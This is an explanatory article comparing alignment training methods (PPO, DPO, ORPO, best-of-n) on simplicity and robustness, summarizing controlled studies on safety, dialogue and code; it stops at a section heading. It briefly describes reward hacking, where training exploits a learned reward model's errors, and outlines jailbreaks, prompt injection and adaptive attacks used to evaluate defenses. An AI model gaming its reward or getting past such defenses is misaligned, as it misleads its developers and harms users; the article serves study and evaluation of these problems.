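# Whether simpler alignment methods have proved more robust

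## What counts as a simpler method and what counts as robust

Alignment methods are techniques for making a language model behave as its developers intend, such as by following instructions, refusing certain requests, and giving useful answers rather than merely plausible ones. Researchers have often presented a new method as simpler than an existing one and expected it to be more robust because it has fewer parts that can fail. This expectation is hard to check because "simple" has at least five meanings in this literature and "robust" has three, and a method can be simple or robust in one sense but not in another.

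### The basic parts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At every step the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 to 128,000 entries according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026). The software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Alignment training changes the policy so that good responses become more probable and bad ones less.

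Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model by imitation. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, lists the drawbacks. Good examples are expensive, the data set stays fixed once training ends, and there is rarely a single correct response when it comes to qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

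A reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before the alignment step, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. Many methods penalize this divergence so that the policy does not drift too far from the text it already produced well.

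Developers build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They train it on pairs of responses in which a human or another AI model has marked the better one. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first response to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A single score has no meaning on its own, because adding ten points to every score would leave the fit unchanged.

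Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. Developers run SFT, fit a reward model, and then train the policy to score well on it while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The number β sets the weight of the distance penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward is only a learned estimate, and without it the policy can exploit the estimate's errors. Researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking when training raises the score so far that true quality falls.

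Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the main algorithm in early large RLHF systems. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of the better ones in small, capped steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Filters outside the model block prompts before the model answers them (input filters) or responses before anyone sees them (output filters).

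### Five ways to count simplicity

The easiest figure to quote is the number of models a method keeps in memory. Roitman counts four for PPO: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value head, which estimates partway through a response how well the finished response will score. DPO needs two, the policy and the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which merges SFT and preference training into one run, needs one. Roitman lists best-of-n as "1+RM", meaning one model plus a reward model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the same counts for PPO and DPO, and adds that PPO's four models require different amounts of computation. PPO updates the policy and the value model, which takes a forward and a backward pass through each, and runs only forward passes through the other two.

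The number of models is only a rough guide to memory use, though. Roitman's sample code for PPO attaches the value head to the policy as an extra output. His DPO code uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The frozen model also serves as the reference, so no second copy is needed. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of policies on one frozen model. Each adapter adds roughly 0.5 to 1.5% to the parameters, so five policies count as five models but add at most about 7.5%.

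Another measure of simplicity is the number of training stages. Liu and colleagues call RLHF a two-stage method (reward model, then policy) and DPO a one-stage method. Both counts leave out the SFT that normally comes first. Starting from a pretrained model, the usual PPO recipe takes three training runs, DPO takes two, best-of-n takes two (SFT and the reward model), and ORPO takes one.

The methods also differ in how many settings need tuning. Roitman lists seven critical ones for PPO: the cap on each update, the starting weight of the KL penalty, a target for the KL divergence, the number of passes over each batch, the learning rate, the batch size and the sampling temperature. Each can be set badly. For example, the policy games the reward model if the KL penalty is too light and stays stuck at the SFT model if it is too heavy. DPO has fewer settings, chiefly β, but fewer settings are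 not always easier to tune. Roitman's chapter on DPO says in one passage that a large β moves the policy "aggressively", but its table labels the largest β "very conservative". The table fits the formula above, where a larger β penalizes distance more heavily. DPO developers also have to choose when to stop training, which is seldom listed as a setting. The paper on over-optimization in DPO warns that the obvious signal, loss on held-out data, is a poor proxy for how often people or judges prefer the model's answers, so a developer who stops at the lowest loss can pick a worse version of the model.

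A fourth count looks at the objective, the formula that training optimizes. For PPO it is

$$L = L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V - V^{\mathrm{target}})^2 + c_2\,H$$

where the first term is the capped policy update, the second trains the value head to predict rewards, and the third (H, for entropy) keeps the policy from settling on one answer too early. The KL penalty is a fourth ingredient, which Roitman's recipe subtracts from the reward before any of this. DPO has a single term. ORPO has two:

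$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \,\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and the odds of a response are P/(1 − P), its probability divided by the probability of anything else. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the second trains it to widen the gap between the two responses' odds. Roitman warns that the two terms can conflict, which makes ORPO harder to debug. ORPO uses the fewest models, but its objective is longer than DPO's.

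The last count is the hardest because it covers work done before training began. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) splits the preparation of preference data into generating candidate responses, judging them, and turning the judgments into pairs, scores or rankings. Each step involves choices. For example, the responses may come from the policy or from a stronger model, and the judge may be a person or a language model. Song cites evidence that language-model judges favor longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers from their own model family. These choices and any biases in the judging affect a DPO run, but they don't appear in its loss or memory count.

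### The same methods, counted twice

Online DPO, a variant described in Roitman's guide, does part of that earlier work during training. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers become a new training pair. The loss is the same as before, but the reward model raises the number of models from two to three. The third column below also adds one model to the count for ORPO, though that figure is not Roitman's.

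| Method | Models in Roitman's count | Models if a reward model labels the pairs | Training runs from a pretrained model | Terms in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3, plus a KL penalty in the reward |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ORPO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Best-of-n | 1 + reward model | 2 | 2 | none for the policy |

*The training runs are those of the standard recipes, with ready-made pairs for DPO and ORPO.*

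On the first count, ORPO uses the fewest models, DPO and best-of-n use two each, and PPO uses four. On the recount, best-of-n ties with ORPO and uses fewer than DPO, while PPO exceeds DPO only by its value head. If one outside model wrote the responses and another judged them before training, counting both raises DPO's total from two to four, the same as PPO's. But the reward model in PPO and best-of-n also learned from comparisons that somebody had to produce, and counting their production in the same way restores the original order. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the process is counted, and a claim of simplicity is hard to test unless that is specified.

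These columns also omit the compute needed to use the model. Best-of-n with n = 16 generates sixteen responses for every one it returns, for as long as the model is in service, while PPO and DPO use most of their compute once, during training.

The same counts apply to filters, with small changes. An output filter that looks for a fixed string adds no model or training, while one that uses a trained classifier adds a model, its own data set and a threshold to set.

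### Three meanings of robust

A method is robust to distribution shift if it keeps working on data that differ from its training data. The shift may come from the prompts, such as a new language or much longer documents, but it may also arise during training. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often generated by another model, and Song notes that the policy then trains on responses it would be unlikely to produce. The pairs also stay fixed while the policy changes during training. PPO avoids this mismatch by generating new responses at each step (on-policy data), but its reward model then has to score responses unlike those it learned from.

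Adversarial pressure is different because someone is looking for the failure. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. Tampering means fine-tuning a released model to remove its safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or targets for which the attack works. Overoptimization is a related problem, although it involves no attacker. The training process searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and it finds more of them as optimization increases.

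Attacks and distribution shifts can overlap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with hundreds of harmful examples, as a distribution shift that its detectors must withstand, but it is also an attack. In practice, the difference is whether the inputs change in response to the defense.

In the remaining sense, a method is robust if training with a different learning rate, random seed or stopping point gives roughly the same model. This matters to anyone repeating published work, because a method that needs exactly the right settings may perform well for its inventors and poorly for everyone else. Roitman's summary table rates the stability of PPO as "low", DPO as "high" and best-of-n as "perfect". Best-of-n has no policy training to go wrong, but its rating doesn't indicate whether a clever prompt can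 get past it.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Tests of adversarial robustness come in two forms. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks written before the defense existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defense and tailors attacks to it. For example, the attacker might use a language model that rewrites the prompt after each refusal, or a program that uses the defended model's gradients to find a string of characters that gets past the defense.

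Testing on a fixed list of attacks and testing against an attacker who adapts can rank the same defenses in opposite orders. For example, one defense might stop 98 of 100 listed attacks because nearly all of them share a telltale phrase, while another might stop 85 by judging what each request would lead to. An attacker who learns how the first defense works can drop the phrase and get through almost every time, but would still have to find a way past the second case by case. A fixed list tests a defense against old attacks, which it can stop by learning what they look like.

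The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the most successful attack of each type against a range of prompt-injection defenses. The average success rate on Qwen3-4B was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defenses that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. The adaptive runs used only 40 initially vulnerable cases per model, because running everything on every case was impractical, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than the exact rates.

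Adaptive attacks also vary widely in effort. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) varies how much the attacker can see, from full access down to ordinary answers only, and gives it a budget of ten attempts over 30 scenarios. A defense that survives ten attempts may still fail against ten thousand, so reports of adaptive results need to include the attacker's knowledge and budget.

### What a fair test needs

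The judgment that a method is simpler has to come before the result. Simplicity can be counted in five ways, so anyone who already knows which method survived can find a count that makes it the simpler one. A dated statement, preferably with the measure specified, prevents people from choosing the count to fit the result.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same starting model, the same preference data and comparable tuning. If PPO's reward model is trained on one set of comparisons and DPO on another, any difference in results may come from the data. Tuning is harder to equalize because the methods have different numbers of settings, and trying each one once favors the method with more forgiving defaults. One way to handle this is to give both methods the same compute budget. Roitman recommends this for comparisons with best-of-n, and he suspects a bug in the PPO if 64 GPU-hours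 of it do not beat 64 GPU-hours of generating and picking responses. The comparison also depends on how many answers the finished system will serve, because best-of-n repeats the generating and picking for every answer.

Comparing methods on one starting model may not be enough, either. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist jailbreaks, ACT and BCT, on the same fixed templates. On GPT-OSS-20B, 4.5% of the attacks succeeded after ACT and none after BCT. On Qwen3-8B the ranking reversed, with none succeeding after ACT and 18.4% after BCT.

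Finally, both methods have to face the same shift or the same attacker. For a shift, this means using the same new prompts. For an adaptive attacker, it means using the same training procedure and starting material, because prompts tuned against one defense are only a fixed list to the other. The comparison of ACT and BCT does this by training an attacker from scratch against every pairing of model and defense, always on the same 15 harmful behaviors, and then testing it on 85 others. The test should also record how well each defended model still does its ordinary work, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

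## DPO against PPO in direct comparisons

PPO and DPO both start from an SFT model, can learn from the same preference pairs, and aim at the RLHF objective given above. Researchers can therefore hold the data and the starting model fixed and change only the algorithm. In two such comparisons from 2024, PPO performed better overall, though it needed additional techniques to do so on code generation. In a later comparison on safety, DPO matched or slightly outperformed PPO.

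### How PPO works

Written out for single responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where 𝒟 is the set of training prompts. The second term is the KL penalty, charged one response at a time. With β = 0.1, a response that is a hundred times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, from its reward.

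The reward r comes from the reward model. In full, its Bradley-Terry assumption for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two scores differ by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded pairs.

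PPO then repeats a loop:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The value head predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. The actual reward minus this prediction is the token's advantage, A. A positive advantage means that the response turned out better than expected.
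4. The software raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It also adjusts the value head so that its next predictions are closer.

A cap limits the size of each change to the policy:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, there is no incentive to raise the token's probability further once that probability has grown by a fifth. The policy then generates new responses and the loop starts again.

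### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023. Their derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any one prompt, the objective can be rearranged into

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. It does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.1. The better response becomes e (about 2.7) times as probable as the other, so the split becomes 73% to 27%.

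This formula is no use for generating text directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ responses of a hundred tokens. DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

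$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so the gap inside σ is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each training step takes pairs from a file, computes the probabilities of both responses under both models, and updates the policy to widen the gap. A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its gap grows, and at a gap of 3 it is about a tenth of its initial value.

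DPO neither generates text nor scores it during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that it therefore needs no reward model, no value model and no slow generation of responses during training. In theory the two methods share an optimum, but with a finite set of preference pairs, DPO can reach a low loss without reaching that optimum. The next section explains the theory behind this.

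### Safety and dialogue in the first large comparison

In early 2024, DPO models often led academic benchmarks, but the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with reward models and PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this discrepancy with experiments on safety, dialogue and code.

For safety, they used SafeRLHF, a data set of more than 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. They started with Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, after SFT on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Evaluation models that were released with SafeRLHF but not used in training rated 41.6% of this starting model's answers safe.

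The Alpaca answers differ from those in SafeRLHF, so DPO trained on answer pairs its own policy would rarely have produced. Its safety rate reached only 55.4%. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the starting model further on the safe answers in SafeRLHF, used the result as the new reference model, and ran DPO again. The rate rose to 71.8%. PPO scored 99.5% with the original reference model and 99.6% with the new one.

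PPO's safety rate had almost no room to rise, so these figures don't show that PPO is insensitive to the reference model. The helpfulness scores, which compare each model with the official SafeRLHF model, had room to rise, and both methods gained about the same amount. DPO went from −4.19 to −1.62 and PPO from 1.69 to 4.47. Some of DPO's gain in safety may also come from the extra fine-tuning, because the second starting model had already learned to imitate safe answers.

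A similar test on APPS, a set of programming problems, is more informative because neither method came close to solving all the problems. Xu and colleagues used either the pretrained version of CodeLlama-13B, Meta's model for code, or its SFT version as the reference. Switching from the pretrained model to the SFT version raised the average share of problems solved from 0.24% to 12.8% for DPO and from 13.8% to 15.1% for PPO. In this test, DPO was far more sensitive than PPO to the distance between the reference model and the data.

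The choice of pairs also mattered. Removing the SafeRLHF pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. PPO's rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6% after the first filter and recovered only to 94.9% after the second. After the second filter, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, against −2.86 for DPO. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and a refusal is always safe. DPO therefore did better than PPO on both measures in this setting, although they claim in their abstract that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases. The unfiltered scores suggest that the two methods started from different reference models, so DPO's advantage here may not come from the method alone.

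Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labeled them, and the model from the previous round became the reference. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. On Llama 1 it reached 100.0%, against 98.6% for PPO. But the answers remained less helpful, scoring −2.96 on Llama 2 against PPO's 1.69. Iterative DPO also loses much of DPO's simplicity because it again requires a reward model and newly generated responses.

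PPO's lead was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a collection of 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses, a reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, a gap that could be due to chance. Human judges preferred PPO's response 45% of the time and DPO's 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

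### The machinery PPO needed for code

The gaps were largest on programming problems, where test cases determine whether an answer is right. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to sort five generated programs per problem into correct and incorrect ones, and took a correct solution from the data set if all five failed.

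With CodeLlama-34B and five attempts at each introductory problem, the SFT model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. PPO's gain over SFT grew with model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly below SFT (29.4% against 30.0%), but it was 2.7 points ahead at 13 billion and 5.8 points ahead at 34 billion. Iterative DPO scored below SFT at all three sizes.

CodeContests is harder. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, which are filtered using the tests in the problem description, and ten are then run on hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for SFT and 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system with 41 billion parameters. DPO solved none, and after one pass through the data it was producing meaningless snippets of code.

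DPO's 0% is a real failure, but the algorithm wasn't the only difference between the two runs. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the data set, while PPO trained on programs the model generated, which were scored by running the tests. Iterative DPO, which also used test results on generated programs, is the closer comparison, and it solved 3.2%. The tuning was also uneven. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate and one β, and they stopped after a single pass through the data because performance was deteriorating. They trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the version that did best on validation problems. The experiment can't rule out that DPO ended in gibberish because its learning rate was wrong.

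PPO's own results depended heavily on its implementation, as Xu and colleagues showed by adding three techniques one at a time:

| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
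| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

*Each row keeps the techniques of the rows above it. The dialogue column uses Llama-2-7B and the others CodeLlama-34B.*

Baseline PPO, with batches of 64 responses, made the model much worse at APPS. Adding advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to average zero and have a standard spread, brought the model back to about the level of SFT. Normalization plausibly matters more for code than for dialogue because a reward of either 0 or 10 produces large, uneven advantages. Larger batches (512 by default) then put PPO clearly above SFT. The last technique slowly updates the reference model as a running average of the policy's weights, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer ties it to the original SFT model.

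On code, baseline PPO did worse than iterative DPO on the same model, solving 18.0% of the introductory problems compared with 34.2%. PPO's advantage on code therefore depended on additional techniques and tuning. In dialogue, baseline PPO scored 0.706 on HH-RLHF, already above both versions of DPO without those additions.

In dialogue, PPO was also more sensitive than DPO to the setting β. When Xu and colleagues doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. PPO still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 0.107 to 0.032.

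### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington controlled the data more tightly. They started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and repeated the comparison on five preference data sets. DPO trained the model directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used the same pairs to train a reward model and trained the policy on prompts from the same set. Four of the sets contained 60,908 pairs each after trimming, and the fifth had 20,465. The researchers evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks in six categories.

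PPO led by an average of 0.7 points overall, a small difference but a statistically significant one. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. The averages hide large differences between the data sets:

| Preference data | Safety | Coding | Truthfulness | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
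| Chatbot Arena (2023) | +12.1 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +2.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

*PPO's score minus DPO's, in points, calculated from the scores that Ivison and colleagues report.*

PPO's coding advantage is the only one of the three that holds on every data set. Its safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare two chatbots' answers. Without that data set, PPO would be 0.2 points behind on safety. Nectar, a set of synthetic comparisons, accounts for most of PPO's deficit on truthfulness.

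The Chatbot Arena result is still relevant to robustness because both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so than PPO. The safety score fell from 91.8 for the SFT version to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, DPO picked up that preference more strongly. The score for following instructions rose almost as much with PPO as with DPO (from 44.2 to 49.7 and 50.8, respectively), so PPO did not simply learn less from the data. But this is one data set, and PPO might not give the same protection against bad preferences on another.

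The data mattered more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference data sets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. DPO on UltraFeedback, the best of the 14, scored higher than PPO on any of the other four data sets used to compare the two algorithms.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback runs on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. PPO again led DPO overall, by 64.9 to 64.1 with a reward model the same size as the policy and by 65.8 to 64.1 with a 70-billion-parameter one. DPO scored slightly higher on safety than PPO with the smaller reward model. They also tried giving PPO a mixture of practice prompts with more mathematics and code. This lowered the overall score from 62.8 to 62.4 on Tülu 2 13B and from 65.8 to 58.9 on Llama 3, below the SFT model's 61.3. Reasoning on Llama 3 fell from 60.8 to 40.6. DPO doesn't use practice prompts, so it can't fail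 in this way. A likely cause is that the reward model had learned only from UltraFeedback and was now scoring a different kind of prompt, though Ivison and colleagues don't isolate this.

### Safety outside the training distribution

By mid-2025, criticism of DPO had become the general view. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as "trading robustness for simplicity" and identifies noisy preference labels as the main obstacle to replacing PPO with DPO at scale. The Chatbot Arena result fits this description, but a comparison from later that year does not.

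*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, EACL workshop, March 2026; preprint 2025) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on the original LLaMA-7B. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. All four methods started from the same SFT model and learned from the same mixture of general and safety preferences.

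The researchers measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. One of the three sets of requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which had also supplied the safety training data. The other two, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, were not used in training. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (in distribution) | BeaverTails (out of distribution) | DataAdvisor (out of distribution) |
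|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

*Share of harmful requests that LLaMA-7B answered harmfully at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Lower is better.*

The four methods were within seven points of each other on the familiar requests, and ORPO looked acceptable. On the new requests, ORPO gave harmful answers more than 40% of the time, and KTO also did much worse. DPO was safer than PPO on two of the three sets and almost equal on the third, without refusing many more harmless requests. DPO refused at most 2.2% of them, and PPO at most 5.2%. A test limited to requests like those in training would have missed most of the difference between ORPO and DPO.

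ORPO needs the fewest models of the four, so its result counts against the expectation that fewer parts make a method more robust. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the imitation term in its loss is the cause, because ORPO's weaknesses resemble those of SFT. However, they started ORPO from a finished SFT model, so they did not test it in its simplest form. Its main attraction is that it merges SFT and preference training into one run.

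DPO performed well but gave longer answers. When it refused a harmful request, it more often explained the consequences or offered an alternative, but it also gave wordy answers to harmless questions. PPO best balanced its handling of harmful and harmless requests. Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's KL penalty, because the model began to refuse harmless requests when it drifted too far from the reference model. They did not search extensively for the best hyperparameters for either method.

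The published version adds Qwen2, a newer model family from Alibaba, on which DPO was much less robust. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% on the familiar requests to 42.4% on BeaverTails and 42.1% on DataAdvisor. ORPO did worse still, at 47.6% and 59.8%, but KTO moved ahead of DPO, at 16.9% and 15.8%. The researchers did not run PPO on Qwen2, so this study can't show whether PPO would have stayed safe on those two datasets. DPO's strong results on LLaMA-7B may be due as much to that model and data mixture as to the method.

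### Sensitivity to settings

Comparisons usually report each method at its best settings, which is little guide to the results an ordinary user will get. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024; published in the NAACL conference's Findings in 2025) measured results across the whole range of settings. It compares DPO with two close variants but does not include PPO. The study trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on SafeRLHF and tested it on HH-RLHF.

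Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it varies more for longer responses. Dividing by length stops length alone from dominating the comparison. SimPO, the other variant, also divides by length but drops the reference model, so it keeps one fewer model in memory than DPO. It instead requires the preferred response to score higher by a fixed margin, γ, which adds a setting that DPO doesn't have.

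The researchers trained each method with many combinations of β, learning rate and number of training passes, using roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within 3% of one another. Compared with DPO's responses, LN-DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's were 23% shorter. Away from the best settings, DPO's scores fell sharply, while the others' did not. Even at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO was well behind. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. Smaller values of β gave DPO its highest scores and also its widest spread.

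These percentiles depend on the ranges Ahrabian and colleagues searched, and a narrower range for DPO would have made it look steadier. Xu and colleagues found DPO almost flat between β = 0.05 and β = 0.2, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues varied both β, from 0.01 to 0.5, and the learning rate. Even so, DPO was not easy to tune, despite having few settings. SimPO has more settings but was less sensitive to them, and dividing by length removed much of DPO's instability.

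Other researchers have since adopted the length-normalized loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference data sets, uses it for eight models of between one and eight billion parameters, with β set to 0.5 for the smallest and 5 for the rest. These values are far above the usual 0.1 because the loss averages over tokens, so a β copied from ordinary DPO would be too small.

### The age of the evidence

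The controlled comparisons of PPO and DPO have used only small or old models. Xu and colleagues used Llama 1, Llama 2 and CodeLlama, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues used Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Janiak and colleagues published in 2026, but the only model on which they ran both methods dates from 2023. The newer models in *When Data is the Algorithm*, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were trained only with DPO. No public study appears to give both methods the same data and comparable tuning on a current frontier model. Reinforcement learning methods without a value head, such as GRPO and REINFORCE, have also partly replaced PPO, so a new study would probably need to compare DPO with something other than PPO.

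The older results give little basis for predicting the result of such a comparison. PPO's gain over SFT on APPS grew with model size, which suggests a larger advantage on bigger models. But Xu and colleagues measured this on one family of code models, with tests that gave almost perfect feedback. PPO led by about one point on both Llama 2 and Llama 3 in the general comparison by Ivison and colleagues, where the reward was only a learned estimate.

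## When removing the reward model helps and when it hurts

In theory, DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but PPO does better in some of the comparisons above and DPO does better in others. The proof assumes that the preference data cover every response, that the models can represent the right answer, and that the preference data are unlimited. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Training without a reward model can be either more fragile or less fragile than training with one, depending on which assumption fails.

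### A response that the loss ignores

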